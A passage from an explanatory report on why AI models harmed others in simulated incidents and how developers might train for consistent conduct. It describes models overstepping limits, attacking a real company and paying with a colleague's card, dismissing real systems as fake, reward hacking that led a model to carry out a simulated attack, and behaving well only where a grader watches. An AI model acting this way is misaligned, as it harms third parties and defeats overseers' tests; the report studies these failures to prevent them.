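Other evidence makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The excuse, like biased reasoning in general, did not become more common during Mythos 5's training. In the tasks where it was concentrated, it fell from 0.65% of episodes early in training to 0.14% late. Late in training, Opus 5 used it more often than Mythos 5 did, at 0.21%, yet Opus 5 did much less harm in the simulated incidents. Biased reasoning doesn't explain the differences between models either. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's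 measure of it but did severe harm about a quarter as often.

Training that rewards models for exploiting flaws in how tasks are graded may be another cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged this, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. Such training can therefore produce the behaviour, but the result doesn't show that it did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic has fixed or removed many of the flawed tasks and added more training in good conduct, so it is hard to say which change helped the newer models more.

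### Better recognition or steadier conduct

A developer could respond by training models to tell real settings from simulated ones more accurately, or to act the same way in both. The case for better recognition is that the newer models did less harm partly because they were slower to call a setting fake. A model that recognises a stranger's live database also has a reason to stop, even if no written rule covers the situation.

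Getting better at telling real systems from simulations would not by itself have corrected Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 could recognise that the systems it had explained away were real, and Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real. Better recognition would also make tests less informative, because a model that can spot every simulation can behave well only in those with a grader, as Fable 5.2 may have begun to do.

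If an agent behaves more consistently across contexts, its guess about which context it is in has little effect on what it does, which addresses both ways a test can mislead. The main drawback is that nobody can fully confirm this consistency, because every deliberate check is itself a test. Matched cases give partial evidence, and a developer can add to it by comparing the results with logs of real use.

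More consistent behaviour is therefore the better main aim, especially for actions that are hard to undo, but an agent still has to recognise what it is allowed to do.

OpenAI warns that penalising a model for the reasoning it writes may only teach it to hide that reasoning, so a developer should grade what the model does, not its remarks about tests. The developer could train the model on matched cases and reward it only if it stays within its permissions in every version. The developer should also penalise reckless acts in a simulation, even when nobody is hurt. For example, the model that paid with a colleague's card was right that it was in a sandbox, but the payment should still have counted as a failure.
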